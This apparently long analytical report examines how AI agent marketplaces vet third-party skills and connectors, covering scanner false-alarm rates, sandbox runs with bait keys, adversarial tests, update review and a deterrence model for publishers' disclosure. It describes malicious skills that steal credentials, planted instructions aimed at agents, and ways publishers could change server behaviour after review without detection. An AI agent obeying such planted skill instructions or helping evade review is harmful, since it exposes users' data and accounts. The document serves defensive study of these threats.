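The title of Snyk's February post about its audit refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that is the number of skills with any security flaw. Some of the detailed figures are also unreliable. The post says that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contained passwords or access keys, whereas *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7% for the same audit.

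Snyk examined ClawHub in early February, during a wave of malicious uploads. By the end of May, the catalogue was much larger, and ClawHub had been blocking skills for months. A low share of malicious skills in a later snapshot may therefore mean that moderators had removed them or that attackers had found other places to publish. The 0.3% figure also depends on ClawScan, which could have missed some malicious skills.

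Even careful human reviewers disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious, and agreed with the label for only 95. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), people reviewed 359 flagged skills. They judged 131 malicious, 80 offensive or dual-use tools, and 27 false alarms, but could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% leaves out the disputed skills and the offensive or dual-use tools.

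### Reading a flagged skill in its repository

A skill that looks alarming on its own can look ordinary when seen with the rest of its project. Many publishers keep skills in a GitHub repository, a shared project folder that also contains the product's code and documentation. For example, a skill that runs database commands makes more sense in the repository of a database program.

Holzbauer and colleagues used this context to reassess flagged skills. They randomly sampled cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analysis had flagged as risky, and were able to copy the repository for 2,887 of them. They then used a language model to assess, from parts of the skill, the documentation and the code, whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. They also scored each repository's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases, or 0.52%,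 still looked suspicious.

That figure is a share of the skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub repository for the researchers to check. It also covers only cases in which the skill fitted its project and the project looked suspicious, so a malicious skill inside an otherwise respectable project might not be among the 15. The researchers reported separately that 4.2% of the cases had weak support from their repositories.

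Two researchers looked at 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them harmless. That supports the view that most flags were false alarms, but with so small a sample, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

Repository context is still useful for sorting flags, especially since the analysis cost about one cent per skill. But marketplaces should not use this context to clear a skill automatically, because an attacker can also publish a plausible project.

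### How rare threats produce mostly false alarms

The proportion of flags that are correct depends on the scanner's error rates and on the base rate, the share of submissions that are malicious. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 submissions and 30 of them are malicious, which is 0.3%, the same share as in ClawScan's verdicts. Its scanner catches 90% of malicious submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

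- **Correct flags:** 90% of 30 = 27
- **False alarms:** 5% of 9,970 ≈ 499
- **Share of flags that are correct:** 27 / (27 + 499) ≈ 5%

If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of the 526 flagged submissions, the work takes 263 hours, about 249 of them on harmless submissions. That is nearly ten hours of review for each malicious submission found, and the scanner still misses three malicious ones. In practice, Unit 42 found five harmful skills still available on ClawHub after scanning. OpenClaw has since deleted them.

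The same scanner would look excellent in a test where half the skills were malicious, because about 95% of its flags would be correct. Test collections often contain similar numbers of malicious and harmless skills, so their precision figures don't apply to a marketplace. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful, because an operator can combine them with its own base rate. Applying the measured rates to the same 10,000 submissions gives these approximate results:

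| Scanner | Malicious submissions flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 28 of 30 | 628 | 4% | 328 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 28 of 30 | 2,213 | 1% | 1,121 |
| VirusTotal | 6 of 30 | 10 | 39% | 8 |

These estimates may understate the number of false alarms. Yang and colleagues also collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. Unless nearly half the catalogue is malicious, which no study suggests, SkillSpector raises far more false alarms there than in the test. Reviewing these false alarms would still have some use, because some of the skills will have real flaws that their publishers should fix.

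The base rate, the share of submissions that are malicious, can change faster than the scanner does. In early February, when Koi found that about 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, the example scanner would have correctly flagged 1,080 of 10,000 submissions and wrongly flagged 440. About 71% of its flags would have been correct, compared with 5% at a base rate of 0.3%. For half its flags to be correct at the lower rate, it could wrongly flag only about 27 of the 9,970 harmless submissions, or 0.27%.

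Requiring a second scanner to flag the same submission would help if the two made unrelated mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first, it would also flag about 24 of the 27 malicious submissions and only 25 of the 499 false alarms, reducing the review to about 25 hours. But real scanners often share mistakes, such as treating any use of a credential as theft. They also look for different threats, so requiring both flags would discard some correct ones that only one scanner could have raised.

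Manually reviewing every flagged skill is also impractical. At 30 minutes each, the 35,600 ClawHub skills with at least one flag would take 17,800 hours, or about nine people working full time for a year. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest holding only skills with critical findings for manual review. In their audit, reviewers would have spent about 267 hours reading 534 skills to find the 76 malicious ones. About one flag in seven would have been correct, at a time when malicious skills were unusually common.

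ClawHub shows users the audit results and lets them decide whether to install a skill. This means less work for the operator, but warnings are less effective when more than a third of the catalogue is labelled "suspicious", and publishers of harmless skills may lose users because of false alarms.

A better arrangement would match the response to the reliability of the evidence. VirusTotal rarely flags harmless skills, so an operator could automatically block files that antivirus programs recognise as malicious and let publishers appeal. It could use language-model findings to decide which skills people read first. For the remaining flags, it could question the publisher before using half an hour of a reviewer's time.

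## Tests, sandbox runs and human reviewers

Scanners can't record what a build does in use, and connectors and hosted agents give them little to scan. Reviewers therefore also test builds in use, mainly in three ways:

| Test | What the reviewer does | What it can show about the declaration | Who usually chooses the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Signs in to a test account, tries sample prompts and compares the results with expected answers | Whether the declared functions work | The publisher |
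| Sandbox run | Runs the build in isolation while recording files, processes and network traffic | Whether the build did anything undeclared during those runs | The operator, often with software that writes the requests |
| Adversarial test | Tries to make the build exceed its limits, leak data or help with misuse | Whether the declared limits hold when someone pushes against them | The operator's testers |

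### Functional tests

OpenAI asks connector publishers for five positive and three negative test cases, a test account with sample data, and a video demonstrating the cases. A positive case gives a prompt, the tools the agent should call and the expected result. A negative case gives a request the connector should not carry out, and the refusal, question or safe alternative the reviewer should see instead.

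In OpenAI's sample submission for a notes plugin, one positive test case is a request for notes about a launch, and one negative case is a request to delete all the user's notes. The publisher names the expected tools, so a reviewer can catch a mismatch even when the answer looks right. For example, a plugin asked to find a note should not also call a tool that edits it.

Test cases submitted by publishers are good at finding declared functions that don't work. OpenAI lists wrong results on these cases among its common reasons for rejection. But the cases are poor at finding undeclared capabilities, since a publisher who is hiding a tool won't submit a prompt that calls it. Reviewers could partly fill this gap by adding their own cases, starting with cases for the tools that change data.

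Anthropic's functional rules for connectors also require every tool to return a successful response to valid input and explain its errors. A tool must not send a whole database when the user asked for a summary. This last rule helps with checking the data declaration, because an oversized reply may contain data the publisher did not declare.

OpenAI scans plugins that contain only skills but doesn't require test cases for them, so publishers never have to show that an agent that has read the skill can do what they promise in the listing.

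### Comparing runs with and without a skill

An agent may complete a task with a skill installed even if the skill contributed nothing. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, which runs each task once with the skill and once without it, using the same model and environment. The testers write the tasks after comparing the skill's description with its files, so the cases don't depend on what the publisher wants to demonstrate.

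SkillTester gives each task a score from 0 to 100:

- **0:** the agent failed with the skill, or never used it.
- **100:** the agent succeeded with the skill and failed without it.
- **20 to 100:** the agent succeeded both times, and the score depends on how much time and text processing the skill saved or added.

If the skill changes neither the time taken nor the amount of text, the task scores 50. Halving both raises the score to 75, and doubling both lowers it to 35. The skill's utility score is the average over all tasks. Wang and colleagues give only hypothetical example scores, so their paper doesn't show how well SkillTester works on real skills.

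NVIDIA has published results from a similar comparison, which covered more than 300 of its own skills in August 2026. With the skill installed, the average score across two coding agents rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 for correct answers and from 97 to 98 for security. NVIDIA wrote both the skills and the test. It ran 85% of the skills only once per task, so the averages are more reliable than any one skill's score. OpenClaw is piloting the same test on ClawHub for official organisations and shows the results on an "Evals" tab.

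A good result with one agent may not carry over to another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested skills on 87 tasks with nine combinations of language model and agent software, running each task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate in every combination, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

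In one scheduling task, a DeepSeek model succeeded in all three runs without the skills but timed out in all three with them. GPT-5.5, using the same agent software, succeeded every time with the skills. A marketplace that publishes test scores should therefore name the model and agent software it used.

Repeating tests also helps separate a skill's effect from luck. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compares results on ten tasks for each skill. It classes a skill as helpful or harmful only if chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

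### Sandbox runs on suspicious skills

Comparing success rates won't reveal a skill that does its job and also steals a password. Sandbox runs can, because they record actions that the user never sees. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Yi Liu, Zhihao Chen and colleagues used such runs to look for malicious skills in two community catalogues in January 2026:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
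| Collected from the catalogues | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in the code or instructions | 4,287 |
| Showed a warning sign while running | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 |

The researchers put each of the 4,287 candidates in a separate sandbox with fake access keys as bait. They ran each skill three to five times under a 60-second limit, using requests a language model had written for that skill. They recorded network traffic, file access and the operations that programs requested from the operating system. A skill that sent a fake key to an outside address, for example, went to manual review.

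Two researchers then independently read the logs and files of all 762 skills that had shown a warning sign, and compared each skill's documentation with its behaviour. They confirmed malice only if both considered it at least probable. Most of the 605 skills they did not confirm were harmless tools with security-related functions, so unusual behaviour in a sandbox does not prove malice either.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills made up 0.16% of the collection, with 21 from one catalogue and 136 from the other. One publisher accounted for 85 of them. The researchers describe the count as a lower bound. When they re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained functions that had not activated during the runs, and the paper doesn't establish how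 many of those skills were malicious. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were not run in the sandbox.

Some of the 157 labels may also be wrong. The catalogues removed every skill that the researchers reported, which supports the labels, although a catalogue may remove a reported skill just to be safe. Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of 157 labels in a recheck that appears to have covered this set.

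In 115 of the 157 skills, the researchers found functions that nobody could have inferred from the public documentation. A reviewer who looked only for undeclared behaviour could have passed the other 42. Reviewers can therefore use sandbox records both to check a skill's behaviour against its declaration and to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable at all.

### Confirming what happened in a run

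Someone still has to decide whether the records show the suspected behaviour. Guo and colleagues needed to confirm that the artificial malicious skills in their benchmark, MalSkillBench, actually misbehaved when an agent used them. They checked each skill in two ways:

1. Software searched the records for specific evidence, such as contact with a particular address or access to a particular file.
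2. A language model read a summary of the records, or the agent's reply, and judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred. Its judgement counted if it reported a confidence of at least 0.7.

Either check was enough to confirm a skill, and together they confirmed 3,214 of 3,757 candidates (85.6%). The rate was 94.5% for skills with malicious code but 75.8% for those that relied on malicious instructions. Code tends to leave definite evidence, such as a network connection, whereas an instruction may change only what the agent writes.

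Two reviewers examined 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with the verdict on all of them. Because the sample included only confirmed skills, it can't show how many working attacks the checks had rejected.

A marketplace would probably do worse, because Guo and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for in each skill, while a marketplace reviewer has only the declaration to go on. They also counted an instruction-based skill as confirmed if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused it. That makes sense for labelling a skill as malicious, but it means the 75.8% is not a success rate for attacks. Accepting either check suits a benchmark better than a marketplace. If a language model's opinion is the only evidence, a person should look at the records before the operator refuses a listing.

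### How many runs are enough

A clean run shows only that nothing went wrong that time. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs, the chance that 100 runs miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of missing it must be no more than 5%:

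n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The reviewer therefore needs 299 runs. Rarer behaviours need many more:

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 2,995 |

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 92% chance of not appearing in eight runs, the number of test cases OpenAI requires. If 10,000 people each used the build once a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

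With a 60-second limit, 299 runs take up to five hours of computer time. Guo and colleagues allowed six minutes per run, which would raise the maximum to about 30 hours. An operator could do this for builds with dangerous capabilities, but probably not for every submission to a large catalogue.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because test runs are rarely independent. Runs that use the same account, prompts and settings tend to miss the same faults. For example, an email assistant might have a fault that affects only very large mailboxes, which 1% of users have. If everyone uses the assistant equally often, the fault appears in 1% of all runs. But a reviewer with one small test mailbox will never see it, even after 299 runs.

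Using more accounts helps, but less than one might expect from the total number of runs. If the reviewer tests 20 randomly chosen mailboxes 15 times each, the 300 runs give only 20 independent chances of including a large mailbox, so the reviewer misses the fault about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

The language model can also change between runs. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) ran every task five times with each set of skills, but compared some results with earlier runs that used no skills. The hosted model may have changed in the meantime. A reviewer with a limited number of runs will usually learn more by varying the accounts, requests and dates than by repeating one test.

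### Adversarial tests

Adversarial testers try to provoke problems, so they may find in one attempt what hundreds of ordinary runs would miss. SkillTester's security tests check for unsafe actions, access beyond the skill's intended role, and leaks of sensitive data. Its testers also check any safety promises in the listing. With the email assistant, for example, a tester could put a harmless instruction in a test message and see whether the assistant sends anything the user didn't request.

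SkillTester scores each of the three groups of tests by the percentage that the skill passes, then averages the scores. A skill with an average of 100 gets the label "Pass", one with at least 80 gets "Caution", and the rest get "Risky". This average can hide a serious failure. A skill that passed every test in two groups but leaked data in half the tests of the third would score 83, enough for "Caution". A marketplace would do better to hold back any build that leaks a password, whatever its average.

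Salesforce's testers also act as attackers. According to Salesforce's *Submit Your Solution for Security Review*, they get a running copy of the product, its documentation and the publisher's own scan reports. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires the publisher to classify each custom action an agent can take by the type of agent it is for and whether it returns public data, which gives testers a specific claim to check.

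Reviewers learn more from an adversarial test that exposes a fault for the publisher to fix than from one that finds nothing, because another tester might have tried something else. Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* describes the review as time-limited and acknowledges that testers don't always find every type of problem at first.

### Which builds get human attention

Skilled testers are scarce, so operators have to choose where to use them. When a publisher submits a connector, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it with the label "Community". Anthropic may then use an automated assessment to select connectors that seem especially useful to Claude users for a slower review, in which people test every tool. Publishers can't apply to be selected.

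Connectors that pass this review get the label "Verified". Anthropic says their tools met its standards for quality and compatibility and complied with directory policy when reviewed, but that the label is not a security audit. Before users connect a Community connector, Claude reminds them that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth. Once connected, its tools can have the same access to the user's accounts as a Verified connector's.

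Choosing connectors for human testing by usefulness has some merit, since a fault in a widely used connector can affect many people. But a connector that few people use may never get a human test, even if it can delete a company's records. Anthropic could also select connectors with destructive tools. If it relied on publishers' labels to find them, automated tests would have to check the labels first, because publishers who wanted to avoid a slow review would have a reason to mislabel their tools.

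Researchers who scan skills often use human reviewers only at the last stage. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven catalogues and flagged 620, of which manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. That is about two-thirds, compared with about a fifth of the 762 skills that reached manual review in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The scan also found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three catalogues, including ClawHub, that already had security checks.

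Neither study shows how many malicious skills its first scan cleared. To estimate this for its own scan, an operator needs reviewers to read a random sample of the builds that passed. If they read 299 builds and correctly find that none is malicious, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of malicious builds among all those cleared is below 1%. The independence assumption is much safer here because the operator draws the builds at random.

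### Rejections, retests and appeals

Salesforce reviews every product of the types its review process covers before listing it. Its operations staff first check that the submission includes everything the testers need, which usually takes one to two weeks. The security team then tests the product, which takes another three to four weeks. OpenAI may use automated scans, manual review or both. It doesn't estimate how long a review will take, and it refuses requests to speed one up.

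| | Salesforce's *AgentExchange Security Review Stages* and related guides | OpenAI's submission guides |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $999 per attempt for paid products, nothing for free ones | None stated |
| Feedback after failure | A report on each type of weakness found | An email with the reason or the failed checks |
| Retest | A new review and another fee if the code needs repair; typically two to three weeks | Correct the problem and resubmit |
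| Dispute | Submit evidence that a finding is a false alarm, at no charge | Reply to the email with reasons and any new information |

Most Salesforce submissions pass on the second attempt. For a paid product, two attempts cost $1,998 and take about six to nine weeks, plus the time the publisher needs to fix problems. The fee gives publishers a reason to test their products properly before submitting, and Salesforce reports that those who skip this testing rarely pass.

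Salesforce charges nothing if the publisher only has to supply something that was missing, such as a working login. If the publisher disagrees that anything is missing, staff will look again for free, so the publisher doesn't pay for a reviewer's mistake, according to Salesforce's *Ask Us to Take A Second Look at Our Submission Verification Feedback*.

OpenAI also lets publishers challenge false alarms before rejection. They must fix required setup and validation errors before submitting, but can ask the review team to consider other automated findings. If OpenAI still rejects the build, the publisher can appeal without changing it.

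Salesforce gives publishers more help with fixing problems. *Submit Your Solution for a Follow-Up AgentExchange Security Review* promises a report that gives, for each type of weakness, an example from the product, steps to reproduce it, and advice on how to fix it. The report doesn't list every instance, so a publisher who fixes only the examples may fail again. An example like this would have helped the publisher who had to ask on OpenAI's forum which annotations a rejection referred to.

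Detailed feedback also shows a dishonest publisher what the reviewers noticed. An operator can reasonably say less if it has strong evidence of concealment, such as a fake key, planted by reviewers, that was sent to an outside address. But most rejected publishers made an ordinary mistake, and they need to know which tool failed, what the reviewer asked it to do, and how the result differed from what the publisher had declared.

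## Keeping approval valid when a build changes

A publisher can release a different version the day after a build passes review. Approval covers the version the reviewer examined and depends on what the scanners and tests could detect at the time. It can become outdated when the build changes or when someone discovers a problem in an unchanged build.

An operator can detect any change to a package by comparing files, but it can't see changes to the code behind a connector or hosted agent.

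OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the guide for software that queries ClawHub, ties each plugin's security record to one release. The record includes the version number, the package hash and the scan result. Installers should request the record for the exact version they are about to install. For skills, ClawHub bases some moderation information on the latest version, so a program that requests information about an older version has to check whether it applies to that version.

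### What keeps a package the same

Operators and users can combine four measures, each with a different guarantee:

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The files match the ones the operator checked | That the check was right |
| Version pinning | The user keeps one version until they choose to change it | That the version is free of known flaws |
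| Signing | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files | That the signer reviewed them well, or at all |
| Repeat scan | The verdict reflects the scanner's current rules and data | That the scanner can recognise every threat |

According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, each new ClawHub release can't be found in search, installed or downloaded until that exact package has passed automated security checks. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

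A hash protects users only if the installer checks the downloaded file against it. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), a security advisory, reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing this check. Version 2026.4.8 fixed the flaw, which was rated medium severity (6.2 out of 10). A hash also covers only the files in the package, not any instructions or programs that the build downloads when it runs.

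Users pin a version to avoid unexpected changes. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *CLI* described a command that pins an installed skill and records the reason. ClawHub's program skips the pinned skill when updating others and blocks even a forced reinstallation until the user unpins it.

A pinned build doesn't receive security fixes, and its scan verdict may also become outdated. When ClawHub's staff rescan plugins in bulk, they scan only the latest release of each plugin, so a user who has pinned an older release may be relying on a scan that nobody has repeated.

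### Signing

To sign a package, someone uses a secret key to create a value that others can check with a matching public key. If anyone changes a signed file, the check fails. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature stored as a separate file in the skill's folder. By default, it covers every other file in the folder, including the instructions, scripts and reference documents. Users can check the signature against a certificate that NVIDIA publishes.

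A signature's value depends on who signs. A publisher's signature shows users that the publisher released a skill, but not whether anyone reviewed it. NVIDIA scans skills for risks, evaluates whether they are useful, and signs them to show that the skill it shipped is the one it reviewed. A marketplace could add its own signature to show the same thing.

ClawHub doesn't appear to sign skills yet. In May 2026, Koc and colleagues showed signing as the last step of its review pipeline, but marked it as proposed but not implemented. In late November, OpenClaw's guide still listed no signature among the security details for a skill or plugin. It mentioned a signed list of files only for bulk exports of the catalogue. Users can check a download against ClawHub's record, but they have to trust ClawHub that the record is right.

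### Repeat scans

In February, OpenClaw announced daily rescans to catch skills that became malicious after approval. A published version can't change, but new evidence about it can emerge, for example when antivirus programs start flagging one of its files. VirusTotal ran the rescans, so they have probably ended now that OpenClaw no longer lists VirusTotal as part of ClawHub's audit. Publishers and ClawHub's staff can still request a new scan of a published version.

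ClawHub marks a plugin's security record "stale" if it is based on outdated information, and advises installers to refresh the record before relying on it. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of 67,453 skills, VirusTotal's results were stale for 233 and missing for another 1,580.

If a later scan or a user report reveals a problem with a plugin, moderators can quarantine the release while they investigate, or revoke it if they had previously trusted it. Either action blocks new downloads but doesn't remove installed copies. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* includes a command that looks up ClawHub's verdict on the installed version of a skill. The command reads the stored result and doesn't start a new scan, so it can't reveal a problem that ClawHub hasn't found.

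Frequent scans also produce more false alarms. Suppose a scanner has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless skill each day, and its daily results are independent. Over a year, it would flag about 31% of harmless skills at least once (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). Real results are less independent, but language-model scanners change their verdicts between runs. An operator could check for known malware every day and repeat the language-model review only when the model, its instructions or the evidence changes.

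### OpenAI's continuous review

OpenAI can't hash a connector's code, so it instead tracks the tool definitions (descriptions, formats and annotations) it imported at submission. After publication, it periodically fetches the definitions from the publisher's server and compares them with the published ones.

OpenAI gives the example of a notes plugin whose publisher makes three changes at once:

| Publisher's change | When the next scan detects it | After the automated checks |
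|---|---|---|
| Adds create_note | Users can't use it yet | It becomes available if it passes |
| Lets search accept a folder | Users keep the old definition of search | The new definition replaces the old one if it passes |
| Deletes archive_note | OpenAI removes it immediately | No check needed |

OpenAI decides on each tool separately. If create_note passes but OpenAI holds the change to search, users get the new tool and keep the old version of search, which lacks the folder option. An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass, even if it has found nothing wrong so far. Deletions don't have to wait, which makes sense because removing a tool gives the agent no new capability.

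While OpenAI holds a change for review, the publisher's server must keep accepting requests in the old format. If an update breaks the published version, OpenAI tells the publisher to undo the update on the server instead of waiting for the review.

Continuous review also covers a tool's sign-in requirements and the server's general instructions to the agent. Moving the connector to a different host requires a new plugin, with its own submission and review. This precaution is sensible because a different host may belong to a different company.

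### What continuous review can't check

OpenAI keeps the definition of each tool but not a copy of the server, so changes to the server take effect before a scan can detect them or anyone can approve them. Publishers can change the server's code or the data it returns without a new scan or submission, as long as the connector still works as its published definitions specify.

A scan can therefore detect a new description or annotation, but not new code behind an unchanged definition. The publisher of the email assistant in the earlier example promised to delete messages within 24 hours, but it could start keeping them for a year without changing any tool definitions.

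Anthropic similarly warns that a developer can change a connector's tools after review, even if the connector is labelled "Verified". It advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave.

Operators could catch more changes by repeating functional tests on the live server, using both the publisher's test cases and their own. A different result would give the operator a reason to question the publisher, though it wouldn't prove wrongdoing. The publisher still has to report changes that outside tests can't detect, such as a longer retention period.

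OpenAI's rules depend more on where a change occurs than on what it does. A publisher must submit a new version for review to correct a spelling mistake in a skill bundled with a plugin, but can often deploy a rewritten server immediately.

### When a change needs a new declaration

A better rule would depend on whether a change affects the build's capabilities. Let D be the capabilities in the current declaration, A those of the approved version, and A′ those of the new version:

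- **If A′ − D is not empty,** the new version has an undeclared capability. The publisher should submit a new declaration, and the reviewer should test the new capability.
- **If A′ − D is empty but A′ − A is not,** the new version has a capability that the publisher had declared but the approved version lacked. It needs a new test.
- **If both are empty,** a notice describing the change is usually enough, along with the routine automated scan.

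The calendar assistant with the unused permission to write files is an example of the second case. If the publisher adds an export function, the declaration already covers that function, but no reviewer has tested it.

Capability lists are too coarse and incomplete to settle every case, so publishers should also answer a few fixed questions with each update, such as whether the build can now delete anything new, contact another service or keep data for longer.

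For the email assistant, the rule could work like this:

| Change | What the operator should require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that deletes messages | New declaration and test | It adds an irreversible action |
| A second company that receives message text | New declaration | A test may not reveal the recipient |
| Keeping messages for 30 days instead of 24 hours | New declaration | The old promise is no longer true |
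| A different language model from the same company | New test | The new model may respond differently to planted instructions |
| Rewritten search code with the same function | New test | The code may have new faults |
| Removal of the sending tool | Notice | The assistant can do less |
| A corrected spelling mistake in the listing | Notice | The assistant works as before |

A change to a skill's instructions should usually trigger a new test, even if its capabilities stay the same, because a small change in wording can alter what the agent does. If an update needs a new declaration, existing users should also see what has changed and agree to it before they receive the update, because they accepted only the earlier capabilities.

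Version numbers don't reliably show how much has changed. ClawHub's program has a command that finds and publishes new or changed skills, and by default it treats each update as a "patch", the smallest version increase. A skill that gains network access can therefore get the same increase as one with a corrected typo.

### Delays to security fixes

Reviewing every update before release would keep some harmful changes from users, but it would also delay security fixes. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long it takes to review an update, and the current version stays available in the meantime. If a bundled skill has a serious flaw, the publisher has to leave the flawed version up or withdraw the whole plugin while the fix is under review. To make another change during that time, the publisher has to cancel the review and resubmit.

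Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how the two risks compare. Let *q* be the chance that an update is harmful and that review would catch it, *H* the harm it would do, *h* the harm from each day without the fix, and *T* the length of the review in days. Waiting is better if:

qH > hT

Suppose *q* is 0.3% and a harmful update would do 100 times as much damage as one more day with the flaw. Review then prevents more harm than it causes only if it takes less than 0.3 days, or about seven hours. If the flaw were a hundred times less serious, the limit would be 30 days. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one review period can't suit every update.

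An operator shouldn't exempt an update just because the publisher calls it a security fix. That would give publishers a reason to use the label for other changes, and *q* would rise. The capability rule is safer. If a fix adds no capabilities, the operator can release it after automated checks and do any further tests within a few days. If a fix needs a new capability, people should review it first, and the operator can block new downloads of the flawed version while they do. The operator should also warn existing users, because the block doesn't protect them.

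A large marketplace gets too many updates for people to review them all. In June, OpenClaw reported that ClawHub was running its full set of scans on thousands of publications a day. Reviewers should concentrate on updates that add dangerous capabilities, whoever the publisher is. OpenClaw's installer skips its release-trust check for skills from official publishers, but a trusted maintainer published the Roku skill carelessly.

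Any change to a connector's code on the publisher's server, including a fix, reaches users immediately. The operator can't delay these changes, but it can decide how often to repeat its tests. Tools that delete records or send messages should get the most frequent tests, because users may not be able to undo the damage.

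## When a disclosure rule deters concealment

Reviewers will miss some dangerous capabilities, however often they repeat their scans and tests. The operator depends on publishers to declare these, but a publisher that does so may lose users or even its listing. A simple model shows when honest disclosure is still in the publisher's interest.

### The publisher's choice

Suppose a publisher knows that a build has a dangerous capability. Concealing it earns *B* if the operator never finds out and costs *F* if the operator does, which happens with probability *q*. Declaring it earns *H*. On average, concealment therefore earns:

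(1 − q)B − qF

A publisher who cares only about these gains will declare the capability if that pays more:

H > (1 − q)B − qF

Collecting the terms with *q* gives H > B − q(B + F), and so:

q > (B − H) / (B + F)

B − H is the extra income from successful concealment. B + F is the gap between getting away with it and getting caught. If B is 100, the operator needs these detection rates:

| Penalty F | Honest income H | Detection rate must exceed |
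|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% |
| 900 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 40 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 100%, so no rate is enough |

The last row describes a marketplace that bans the capability, removes any listing that hides it, and takes no other action. Even if detection is certain, publishers earn no less by hiding the capability than by disclosing it, and they earn more if there is any chance of escaping detection. Better scanners can't make disclosure more profitable than concealment unless the operator also adds a penalty or gives honest publishers something to gain.

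Increasing what publishers earn from honest disclosure (H) can deter concealment as well as a harsher penalty (F) does. Raising H from 0 to 40 lowers the required detection rate from 50% to 30%. Achieving the same reduction through penalties alone would require raising F from 100 to about 233. The publisher of a payment assistant may earn something from honesty if the marketplace lists the assistant with conditions, but nothing if the marketplace bans it. For a publisher who wants to steal passwords, H is close to zero under any rule, because almost nobody would install a weather tool that declared it collects passwords.

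The formula assumes that a publisher who gets caught keeps none of B. If the operator finds the capability only after the publisher has collected half of B, the required rate in the second row rises from 30% to 40%. Finding an undeclared capability before listing therefore deters concealment more than finding it in a later scan.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they reduce what honest publishers earn. Suppose the operator wrongly punishes 20% of honest publishers, who lose H and pay F. If F is 100 and H is 40, honest publishers earn 12 on average, and the detection rate needed to deter concealment rises from 30% to 44%.

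### Severe penalties or frequent detection

The economics of deterrence starts from a similar calculation. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Better-paid lawful work reduces offences in Becker's model, as a higher H does here.

Becker's penalty is everything an offender loses by being caught instead of escaping, which is B + F for the publisher. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the detection rate and doubling the penalty leaves their average outcome unchanged. Because detection costs money, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost no offenders and punish the few who are caught very severely.

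That conclusion depends on people's attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, cautious people respond more to the severity of punishment than to its likelihood. Becker notes a common view among people with judicial experience that likelihood deters more, but in the model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

Marketplaces can take away only what a publisher has at stake, such as a listing, an account or a reputation. A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs has about an 8% chance of appearing in eight test runs. If those runs were the only check and H were zero, F would have to be about 1,200, or twelve times what concealment could earn.

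Where F can't rise that far, the operator gains more from improving detection than from raising F by the same proportion. With B and F both at 100 and a detection rate of 50%, raising the rate by a tenth, to 55%, reduces the average return from concealment by 10. Raising F by a tenth, to 110, reduces it by only 5. Detection has the larger effect because it takes away B as well as imposing F.

### What users can infer from silence

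An operator might not need to punish silence if users assumed the worst about anything a publisher left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it. A seller with three apples could say "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty. "At least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number, even without any competitors.

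Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

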